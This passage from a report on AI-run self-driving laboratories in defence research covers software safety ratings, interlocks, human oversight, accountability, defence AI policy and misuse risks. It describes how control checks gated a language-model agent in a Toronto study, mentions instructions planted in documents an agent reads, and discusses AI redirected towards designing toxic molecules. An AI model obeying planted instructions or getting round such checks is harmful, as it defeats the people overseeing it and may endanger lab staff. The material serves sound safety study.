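| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic harm, such as a death | Critical harm, such as a permanent partial disability | Marginal harm, such as an injury with lost working days |
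|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety devices have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, and each hazard has independent back-up protection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs people's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 |

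If software alone controls the heat in the overnight reactor, and a release of the contents could kill someone, the software is in category 1 and its index is 1. According to another set of NDIA slides, engineers then have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Adding a separate thermostat that has time to cut the power moves the software to category 2, but the index remains 1 because a death is still possible.

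The laboratory has two ways to lower the index to 2. It can redesign the system to fit category 3, so that the software only sends a heating request, which a separate controller must complete, and each hazardous condition has redundant protection. Or it can keep the thermostat and use so little toxic material that the worst credible result is a permanent partial disability. At an index of 2, the standard no longer requires analysis of the code itself.

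This difference matters for an AI planner because engineers can read the code of a temperature controller, but nobody can usefully check line by line the billions of numbers that a language model's behaviour depends on. If the required work is incomplete, the standard rates the hazard as a high risk at an index of 1 and a serious risk at an index of 2, and a high risk has to be accepted by a more senior official. Laboratories therefore have a strong incentive to keep the planner from directly controlling anything dangerous.

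A planner that learns is also harder to assess, because a safety assessment applies to a particular version of the software. With a Bayesian optimiser, engineers can reasonably treat the fitting program as fixed and its changing predictions as data that may be wrong. This approach is harder to defend for a commercial language model that its supplier can update without notice. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, pointed out that developers of AI, unlike developers of traditional code, need to state how likely their software is to succeed at a critical task.

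The standard has been slow to address AI. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the defence purchasing guide AcqNotes, says that engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomy. But a speaker at an NDIA event in 2023 said that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to NDIA slides, by 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and a new version, F, was under discussion. Other NDIA slides describe a planned AI training course that would combine the standard with separate guidance on machine learning.

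### Explosives and nuclear facilities

Explosives-safety rules are based on the assumption that the material may go off despite every precaution. Their basic principle, in the US military and elsewhere, is to expose the fewest people to the smallest amount of explosive for the shortest time. Engineers estimate the largest explosion that could credibly happen and protect people with distance, barriers and limits on quantity. The distance needed to protect people from blast grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity, so eight times as much explosive needs about twice the distance. Protection from fragments may require a greater distance.

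Rules based on the quantity of explosive work well even when the planner learns, because a gram does the same damage whether a person or software ordered the experiment. The laboratory still has to show that it enforces the quantity limit. A dispenser that cannot hold more than a gram is better evidence than code that forbids larger doses, but it could still deliver many doses to the same vessel. Finished samples also count towards the total, so a laboratory that makes 50 one-gram samples a day and stores them together may have to plan for a 50-gram explosion.

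The protection is least reliable for new materials, because it depends on assumptions about how powerful and how sensitive the material is. A planner that searches for more powerful explosives is trying to go beyond the materials already known. The safety case therefore needs a cautious upper limit on the energy in each sample, and sensitivity tests on very small amounts before the robot handles more.

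The Department of Energy uses a different system, called the safety basis, for facilities with significant amounts of radioactive material. Under its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, the operator writes a documented safety analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the measures that prevent or limit them. The operator also writes technical safety requirements, which set binding limits on how the facility runs, such as which equipment must be working before an operation can start. The department must approve both. The result is similar to a safety case, and the operator has a legal duty to stay within it. A chemistry robot in a non-nuclear building at the same site would come under the department's worker-safety rules instead.

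When someone proposes a change, the operator checks whether the approved analysis still covers it. The department must approve the change before it is made if it could make an accident more likely or more severe, introduce a new type of accident or reduce a safety margin. This works when people propose changes occasionally, but a planner that orders 50 different experiments a day would overwhelm the reviewers.

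The practical answer is to approve a range of experiments once, on the assumption that the planner might order anything within it, including the most dangerous combination. As the planner learned, it could choose different experiments within the range, but any request outside it would have to wait for a review. The range would be the laboratory's operational design domain, with legal force. However, the most dangerous combination may require limits so tight that they could exclude the materials the laboratory hoped to find.

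### Why independent interlocks carry most of the argument

A record of runs without incident is limited evidence that a planner is safe. *Safe-SDL* suggests that a system should move to a higher level of autonomy only after completing a number of operations, typically hundreds, without incident. As with the 299 parts in the earlier qualification example, 300 such runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100, which would still allow up to 175 incidents a year in a laboratory running 17,500 experiments. The record is also weak evidence about experiments unlike those already tried, which are the ones the planner is meant to find.

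Safety engineers often avoid the problem by assuming that the software will fail. In a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1, according to the NDIA slides on software ratings. For a planner, this means assuming it will order the most dangerous action available to it. The safety case then rests on interlocks, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

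Suppose that something pushes the overnight reactor towards overheating once a year, and that the thermostat and the relief device each fail to act 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both devices fail together 1 time in 10,000, which meets the claim of less than 1 in 1,000 a year. But if a tenth of each device's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as corrosion or a technician's mistake, they fail together about 1 time in 900. The claim is then false, even though each device is as reliable as before.

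A case that relies on interlocks therefore needs evidence that they are independent of the planner and of one another. The thermostat should not share the control system's sensor, and nobody should be able to change its setting through the planner's network connection. Using devices that work on different principles also helps. *Safe-SDL* recommends passive devices as the last layer of protection for high-pressure equipment. One example is a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure without electricity or software.

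Interlocks have to be tested because a broken one looks the same as a working one. Suppose the thermostat breaks once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the thermostat is out of action 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200. If the thermostat had to prevent overheating once a year, it would then fail to do so about once in 1,200 years.

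That figure holds only if dangerous events are rare. If the planner's commands exceeded the limit every day, the next one would come within a day of the thermostat breaking, long before the monthly test. The thermostat would then fail to stop overheating about once in 50 years. Software limits and barrier functions are therefore worth having even when the safety case doesn't count them, because they keep the interlock from being used as an ordinary control. Engineers should investigate every interlock trip as a near miss.

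Interlocks can act only on what a simple device can measure, such as temperature, pressure, weight or an open door. These measurements may not reveal that someone has swapped two bottles, or that two apparently compatible chemicals are forming a toxic gas. For such hazards, the laboratory has to rely more on controlling which chemicals enter the room and checking their identity. If the evidence for those measures is weak, the laboratory should narrow its safety claim, for example by allowing unattended runs only with chemicals that are safe in any combination.

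Some processes are also too fast for an interlock. *Safe-SDL* cites a technique that heats materials above 3,000 K (about 2,700 °C) within milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to react and very little for an interlock. Engineers can instead limit the energy stored in the equipment before the run begins to an amount the enclosure could withstand if all of it were released.

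## Can people still oversee a laboratory that runs day and night?

If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a day and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is more than a working day, even without breaks or time to look into odd results. Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 protein mixtures in six months, or roughly 200 a day, and reviewing those at the same pace would take nearly 17 hours a day. Reviewing whole plates would be quicker, but spending five minutes on a 384-well plate allows less than a second per well.

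Laboratories therefore have to decide whether a person must approve every experiment, approve a campaign's limits once, or step in only when an alarm goes off.

A reviewer who approves every experiment can stop a strange request, such as one for a negative volume of water, before a machine acts on it. But approval does nothing about a vial that the robot drops afterwards, and a reviewer who sees experiments one at a time may not notice a slow drift in the results. At night, either the equipment waits until morning or the reviewer approves the experiments in the evening, before seeing the results that should shape them.

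A person who approves the limits can think carefully once, with colleagues and without a queue of requests waiting. One good limit rules out thousands of bad experiments. But the approver has to anticipate the most dangerous combination the limits allow, and the software will enforce a limit even if it is badly chosen.

Relying on alarms takes the least staff time. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots stop when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the student can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. This is reasonable for powders that can safely sit until someone wakes up, but not for the self-heating vessel described earlier, which reached its limit 20 minutes after the heater turned off. A hazard that develops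 that quickly needs an interlock. Alarms also miss any fault that no sensor detects, including a measurement that finishes normally but gives the wrong result.

### The Toronto campaign

A University of Toronto study published in November 2026, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested approval by limits on a real instrument. DARPA paid for part of the work, so it counts as defence research by its funding, although the chemistry was civilian. Researchers prepared 28 small reactions by hand in the wells of one plate, using six chemical treatments at four strengths each, plus four controls. They wanted to know which well produced the most of a known dye.

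A language-model agent chose the order of the measurements, submitted them, interpreted the results and decided which to repeat. Each measurement used one injection, a tiny sample that the instrument drew from a well. The agent could not approve its own campaign, measure a well outside the approved list, exceed the injection limit, delete records or alter the log of its own actions. Each request to measure a well had to pass four layers of checks before it reached the instrument or immediately afterwards:

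1. Software around the agent checked that the emergency stop was off, that a researcher had allowed the agent to act, and that the request was within the approved limits.
2. The records server checked that the sample existed and belonged to the right project, and opened a record before the measurement joined the queue.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked its state, the length of the queue and the list of approved methods.
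4. A final check of the instrument's status, immediately after submission, looked for runs that had failed to start.

The agent used its software tools 465 times in the main campaign workspace, and the checks refused or delayed 12 of those requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
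| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| A researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 |
| The queue of 20 runs was full | 1 |

Most of these were housekeeping errors. The most important refusal for oversight came when the agent tried to start a measurement before a researcher had allowed it to act. The agent then posted the request for a person to review. The checks never had to refuse an unapproved method or an injection over the limit, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well they would withstand an agent that repeatedly tried to bypass them.

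The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A person could have reviewed those 13 requests in about an hour, but would have had to be available throughout, because requests came every 39 minutes on average. At this pace, the main benefit of approving limits rather than each request was that nobody had to wait for the next request.

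The agent showed good scientific judgement. It got usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same best well. But the team had made each mixture only once, so the ranking could partly reflect differences in preparation.

The campaign also exposed a weakness in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without formal approval. The software then enforced it as it would an approved limit.

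The change did no harm, and the campaign stayed within the original limit, ending after exactly 20 injections. But the checks used whatever limit was in the record, so anyone who could write to it, including an intruder or a faulty program, could have changed what the agent was allowed to do. A safer design would send every amendment back for approval, keep the old limit beside the new one, and have the instrument's computer reject limits without a valid approval.

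The limit of 30 injections applied only to those within the campaign. Another 12 injections took place outside it, 11 of them single measurements before the campaign's approval, bringing the plate's total to 32. This hardly matters for tiny samples of dye, but a limit on an explosive or a toxic gas would have to cover everything in the room, whichever campaign it was for.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in operation. It is designed to block new requests but let any measurement already under way finish. That is sensible for an analyser but would not be enough for a heated reactor.

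The team also replayed the stored measurements to see how the agent behaved under different limits on the number of injections. When allowed 8 or more, it always found the best well, typically on about the seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. In the single replay that allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only on the 21st. If further runs show the same pattern, a person who sets a high limit will also slow the search.

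The study covers one reaction, one instrument and one campaign, and the agent only measured samples that people had already made. None of the checks tested whether an experiment was chemically dangerous. The team suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. An approver in a defence laboratory would need at least that, because a properly authorised request can still be a bad idea.

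### Why people miss what they are supposed to watch

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. The volunteers with the aid missed more events when it failed to mention them, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

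Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo, so someone approving the plates one by one would rarely have seen a flawed one. Better planners make the reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer gets less practice at rejecting designs.

Military operators have had the same problem with higher stakes. In 2003, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, US Patriot missile launchers fired in error, and one shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

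Too many alarms can overwhelm even an attentive operator. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms turn out to be false, can develop unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory has one false alarm a night and one real emergency every 100 nights. About 99% of the alarms that wake a student on call are false, so the student has good reason to go back to sleep. Refineries and reactors have trained operators awake on shift, whereas a self-driving laboratory, which usually contains much less dangerous material, may have only one person on call by phone at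 night.

Laboratories can make oversight easier by waking people only for urgent faults and by planting harmless test errors to check whether reviewers notice them. They can also have reviewers examine a random sample carefully instead of skimming everything. If a person spends 20 minutes on each of 10 experiments, chosen from a day's 100, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. A fault that affects 5% of experiments, and that a careful reviewer would recognise, has about a 40% chance of appearing in the first day's sample and a 97% chance of appearing within a week. A single dangerous experiment has only a 10% chance of being sampled, and the review may come too late to prevent harm. Sampling is therefore useful for finding persistent faults, but laboratories still need limits and interlocks to protect against rare, severe ones.

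### Who answers for an accident or a false result?

Suppose an automated reactor overheats at three in the morning. On Monday the vendor updated the language model, on Tuesday a contractor replaced a temperature sensor, and on Wednesday the principal investigator, who leads the project, raised a limit. The safety officer had approved the original set-up, and a commander had accepted the remaining risk. Each of them can blame somebody else, and the planning software cannot be held responsible.

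A laboratory can avoid much of this argument by assigning each decision before the campaign starts. One sensible division would be:

| Person or organisation | Should answer for |
|---|---|
| Principal investigator | The purpose, the requested limits and any scientific claim |
| Safety officer | Whether the safety case covers those limits, and who may change them |
| Contractor | Installing, calibrating and testing the equipment as agreed |
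| Commander or agency official | Accepting the remaining risk and providing enough staff |
| Vendor | Describing the model accurately and giving notice of changes |

In the example, the investigator would have to explain why the limit changed, and the safety officer would have to explain why the system allowed the change without review. The contractor would have to produce the sensor's calibration record. The vendor would have broken its contract if it had promised not to update the model without notice, but the laboratory would still have to explain why an unexpected command could overheat the reactor. Courts and military inquiries might divide the blame differently, depending on the contract and the country.

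People should also be accountable for false results. If an armour material fails because the software misread a measurement, the investigator who reported the result should answer for the claim, and the official who qualified the part should answer for relying on it.

The person on call is easy to blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The graduate student who sleeps through an alarm could become one, though the people who decided that one student could safely supervise the whole laboratory bear more responsibility.

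### Do defence AI policies reach the laboratory?

The best-known US policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), barely applies to laboratories. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A robot that mixes explosives is excluded because it does not select and attack targets, even though it may be more dangerous to the people nearby than many weapons are.

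The directive would also leave out most laboratory research because its reviews come later. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work, the phase that includes laboratory research and early prototypes. Even for weapons, the public knows little about how the reviews work. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

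The directive does repeat five broader principles that the department adopted in 2020 for all its AI. Three of them suit a self-driving laboratory well. Staff must remain responsible for the AI they use, and they must be able to understand and audit how it works and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify how many experiments one person may supervise or who must approve a changed limit.

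Their future is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a departmental order that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implies that the department will reconsider its earlier restraints.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is a newer policy with a wider reach. It covers AI across the national security agencies and directs the energy secretary to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, so it appears to apply to weapons laboratories. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

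The definition sets no time limit for corrective action. A student who checks the cameras from bed can monitor the laboratory and take corrective action, but perhaps too late to stop a vessel from bursting. Laboratories would have to turn the definition into a measurable requirement, such as reaching a safe state within 30 seconds of a stop command.

The memorandum also holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. They offer little help in deciding who is responsible for a laboratory fire.

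Its rules for vendors are more directly useful. Agencies must make sure no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. For a laboratory planner, this would prevent the surprise update in the reactor example. It would also prevent a vendor who discovered a dangerous fault from switching the planner off, so the laboratory would need its own staff who could do so.

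Several of the detailed rules are late or unpublished. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights "lip service".

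In the 2026 defence act, Congress also required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These could include models that plan experiments. For 2027, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which is still very different from chemistry.

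A House Armed Services Committee summary of the House bill also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. The programme could begin to fill the gap in accident records if it covered laboratories. It appears among the cybersecurity provisions, which suggests that the main concern may be hacked or faulty software.

British policy is less tied to weapons. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI throughout its life cycle and puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One requires clear human responsibility for an AI system's outcomes and a defined way for people to control it. Defence organisations must also appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. A planner in a ministry laboratory would probably come under these rules, but they are general, and the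 laboratory would still have to decide who may approve a campaign and who responds to problems at night.

### What an inquiry needs to know

Rules about responsibility are useful only if investigators can find out what happened. After an accident, a provenance record should allow them to establish:

- what the approved limits were, and who changed them, when and why
- which version of the planner was running, what data and instructions it had, and what it requested
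- which checks allowed, edited or refused each request
- what the machines did, and what the independent sensors recorded
- which materials and calibrations the laboratory was using
- which alarms went off, who received them and how that person responded

The Toronto system keeps much of this. It stores the raw measurements, versions of the plan, conversations with the agent, and every tool request with its result. It attributes changes to both the agent and the researcher who owns the workspace, so an investigator can identify a responsible person. But people prepared the plate by hand, and the team has yet to build its planned single log, which would also cover sample preparation and human interventions. If a manual transfer caused the two failed wells, as the agent suggested, even a complete record of the instrument would not show what went wrong.

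Google's VERID system offers a fuller model for recording the physical work. Delley and colleagues describe a record that combines snapshots of the equipment's state, a line-by-line log of commands, instrument readings and video from above and from the side, all timed by one clock. Side-view video allowed a person to see the dye settling in the earlier dilution test. The shared clock matters because if two computers' clocks disagree by three minutes, a command that caused an alarm can appear to have come after it.

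Investigators cannot rely on running the planner again, because a language model may answer differently the second time and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The laboratory has to save the exact inputs and outputs. The agent's written reasons are evidence of what it produced, but the laboratory should not treat them as proof of why the agent chose an action. A copy that neither the agent nor the operators can edit, kept in another building, would protect the record from fire and tampering.

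Anyone investigating an accident in a classified laboratory may need both a security clearance and specific permission to see the project. These requirements can exclude the people best able to explain the accident, such as the vendor's engineers or an outside specialist in the reaction. They also keep other laboratories that use the same robot from learning what went wrong.

It helps to store safety information separately from the scientific results. Alarm times, interlock trips, sensor failures and changes to the limits may be much less sensitive than the composition of an explosive. The separation is never perfect, because a detailed record of temperatures and quantities can reveal a recipe even if it doesn't name the ingredients. Someone with clearance has to check what the records would reveal together. Treaty compliance reviewers could use the same safety records, under similar restrictions.

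Software may soon do some of that sorting. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department is testing AI to manage classification, after a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Such a tool could help release safety lessons sooner. It could also wrongly release part of a recipe or withhold a warning that another laboratory needed, so a person would still have to review its decisions.

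## Could these laboratories be misused, attacked or robbed of their secrets?

The detailed records that help investigators reconstruct an accident would also help a thief copy the research. The network connection that lets a student deal with a fault from bed could let a stranger send commands. A self-driving laboratory therefore needs protection against four kinds of people:

- a customer who pays for experiments and hides what they are for
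- an insider who already has permission to use the laboratory
- an intruder who breaks into its computers and alters commands or data
- a spy who copies the results

Most of the public research is about customers of commercial cloud laboratories and about biology. Much less deals with insiders or with laboratories that study explosives and materials.

### A customer with a hidden purpose

A cloud laboratory gives its customers equipment they do not own and robots that do much of the skilled handling. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) examine what this could mean for chemical and biological weapons in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They think a government with a small research team and no advanced laboratory could develop far more than it can now, and that a small group could need fewer qualified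 people and less time for development and testing.

In both cases the help would cover only part of the work. A weapon also requires critical materials, larger-scale production, a means of delivery and practical know-how that people rarely write down. Brockmann and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud laboratory for military-scale production undetected. Customers also still need laboratory experience, because they can't watch the experiment in person and have to define it properly and foresee where it may fail.

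A closed loop could reduce the need for that experience, since the software selects what to try after a failure. But the loop can improve only what the laboratory measures. It does not cover large-scale production or delivery, just as it does not cover the qualification of a new armour alloy.

Sources disagree on how many laboratories offer this kind of access. *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, records the size, location, number of instruments and scientific focus of 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, and discusses how someone could misuse them. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that most of the 15 appear to be private companies' internal platforms and that only a handful sell their services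 to outsiders.

The biologist who wrote the post also argues that these services offer customers little anonymity. Contracts at Emerald Cloud Lab reportedly start above $250,000 a year. New customers have to work with the provider's staff to adapt each experiment to its machines, and the staff ask what the experiment is for. The biologist is more worried about contract research organisations, where people do the work by hand, because they are better suited to unusual, small-scale experiments.

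This fairly describes the market in early 2026, but much of the protection comes from inconvenience, which providers are trying to remove. Ginkgo now advertises runs from $39, and language-model agents can already draft protocols for some orchestration software. If customers no longer need to talk to anyone, providers will have to replace those conversations with deliberate checks.

### What the providers check now

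According to Brockmann and colleagues, new customers generally have to give personal information, a company or university affiliation and payment details. Press reports and journal articles about security have led at least some providers to screen the experiments as well. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that most but not all cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious activity.

One major cloud laboratory has gone further and joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to check customers and the DNA sequences they order. American cloud laboratories have also reported that working with the authorities helped them improve their checks on customers and experiments.

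Screening customers is hard even for a careful provider. A list of dangerous organisms and chemicals helps when a customer asks for something on it, but Brockmann and colleagues write that there are few warning signs when the aim is to develop something new. It is also unclear how far a provider can verify a customer's affiliation, and the researchers expect customer checks to hinder small groups more than governments.

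Start-ups often have few compliance staff, and some may not know which rules apply to them. Brockmann and colleagues therefore recommend that governments identify the cloud laboratories in their countries, contact them early and publish guidance written for them. They also want the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, to discuss security standards for cloud laboratories. A shared standard would be valuable because a customer rejected by one provider could otherwise go to another that does no checks.

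### From dangerous designs to working experiments

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published by Urbina and colleagues in 2022. It describes an exercise with software that their company used to design medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers set it to search for them instead, it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons.

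The exercise showed how little effort it took to turn a beneficial program towards a harmful goal. But the team made none of the molecules, so it did not show how many could be made or would be as toxic as the software predicted.

Since then, AI has moved beyond designing molecules to planning experiments and directing the machines that run them, as in the OpenAI and Ginkgo project. Design software has improved too. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Because of the risk of misuse, Anthropic does not make protein design and some other biological research abilities generally available in its most capable model.

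The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated biological design before anyone knows whether it is useful or dangerous. A self-driving laboratory speeds up both steps, so access to the laboratory may matter as much as access to the AI model that generates the designs.

### Does AI help novices at the bench?

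*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this question, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

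Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, which together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

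| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual rate | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models therefore gave no significant advantage on the complete workflow. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full analysis. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

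After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

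Participants' difficulties help to explain the result. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and novices could not easily recognise the mistakes. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like.

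By contrast, in the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks. None of them had to keep cells alive or handle a pipette, so a person could score well on these tests and still fail in Cambridge.

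Neither study tested novices who had both a language model and robots. Robots could take over the handling, but they would not have corrected the wrong sequences and materials. Today's models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025 and would probably make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or the effect of models connected to automated equipment. However, the trial was easier than the real work would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

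### Insiders

An insider can misuse a laboratory without deceiving a provider or breaking into a network. Bench work offers some protection, because colleagues may notice unfamiliar materials or somebody working on the wrong project. A self-driving laboratory loses much of this informal supervision when it runs overnight with nobody in the room.

Automation also changes who counts as an insider. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *The Cyber Threat to Research Laboratories* notes that Canadian laboratories licensed for the most security-sensitive biological agents have extra access controls and screen their personnel. In an automated laboratory, a programmer or maintenance contractor who never touches a sample may be able to do as much as the scientist in charge, so these checks need to cover them too.

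In return, the laboratory gets much better records. Software can log every command and weigh every bottle, and staff can compare the amount of material that left the store with the amount the experiments used. They need to do this often, because a harmless dispensing error of 1 milligram per run would add up to 17.5 grams over a year in a laboratory that does 17,500 runs annually. A weekly comparison would have to allow for only about a third of a gram.

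In the Toronto campaign, a raised limit went into the record without formal approval, which shows why one person should not be able to both request and approve a change. Requiring a second person to approve new limits, new materials and access to the log makes misuse harder, though it slows ordinary work and does not help if the two collude. An insider would still have to get material out of the building and would face the same problems of scale and delivery as an outside customer.

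### Intruders

An intruder in a laboratory's network can steal or destroy files, as in any office, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that a disruption could also lead to a loss of containment and expose staff or the surrounding community to dangerous biological material. Laboratory equipment is becoming more complex and more connected, which gives intruders more ways to get in.

An intruder can use only the materials and machines already in the laboratory, and an independent interlock blocks a dangerous command whether it comes from a faulty planner or from the intruder. The measures that prevent accidents therefore also limit much of the physical damage an intruder could do.

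They do little to protect the data. In the earlier worked example, one inflated reading made the planner abandon a promising candidate. A faulty sensor produces such readings by chance, but an intruder could choose false values that looked believable. A defence laboratory might then spend a year on the wrong alloy or recommend armour that was weaker than recorded.

To detect this, the laboratory can have each instrument digitally sign its raw measurements, so that any later change shows. It can also measure reference samples and have a second team remake the best material on separate equipment before anyone relies on it. Remaking the material is the stronger protection because it does not depend on the first laboratory's computers, but it is also more expensive and happens only after the campaign has spent its budget.

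Language-model agents are also vulnerable because they read papers, manuals and messages from outside, and may follow instructions that someone has planted in them. Such instructions can do less harm if the agent does not control the instruments directly, as is the case in several of the systems described earlier.

### Spies

A self-driving laboratory records every condition, measurement and failure in a form that other computers can read. Stealing its data would therefore give a spy more information, in a more usable form, than copying a traditional handwritten notebook of selected results. Brockmann and colleagues warn that cyberattacks could target the experimental data that cloud laboratories store. They also mention slower ways for a state to obtain technology, such as buying a start-up or proposing apparently harmless scientific cooperation.

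Records of failed experiments may be the most valuable data a self-driving laboratory holds. Brockmann and colleagues list the shortage of such data among the current limits on the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology. Self-driving laboratories help to supply it, both to other scientists and to anyone planning harm.

Someone who stole a laboratory's records would still have to make the process work with different furnaces, suppliers and calibrations. Even a small change can matter. Ginkgo's best protein mixture gave less than a tenth of its original yield when the team moved it to a different container. A government with good laboratories could work through these differences much more easily than a small group could, so espionage by governments is probably the more immediate concern for defence research.

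### Secrets that no single result reveals

Officials usually decide whether to classify each document or result separately, but several unclassified results can reveal something sensitive when combined. One data set might show which alloys a laboratory tested, another the impact speeds, and a third the plate thickness. Together they could suggest which weapon the armour was meant to stop.

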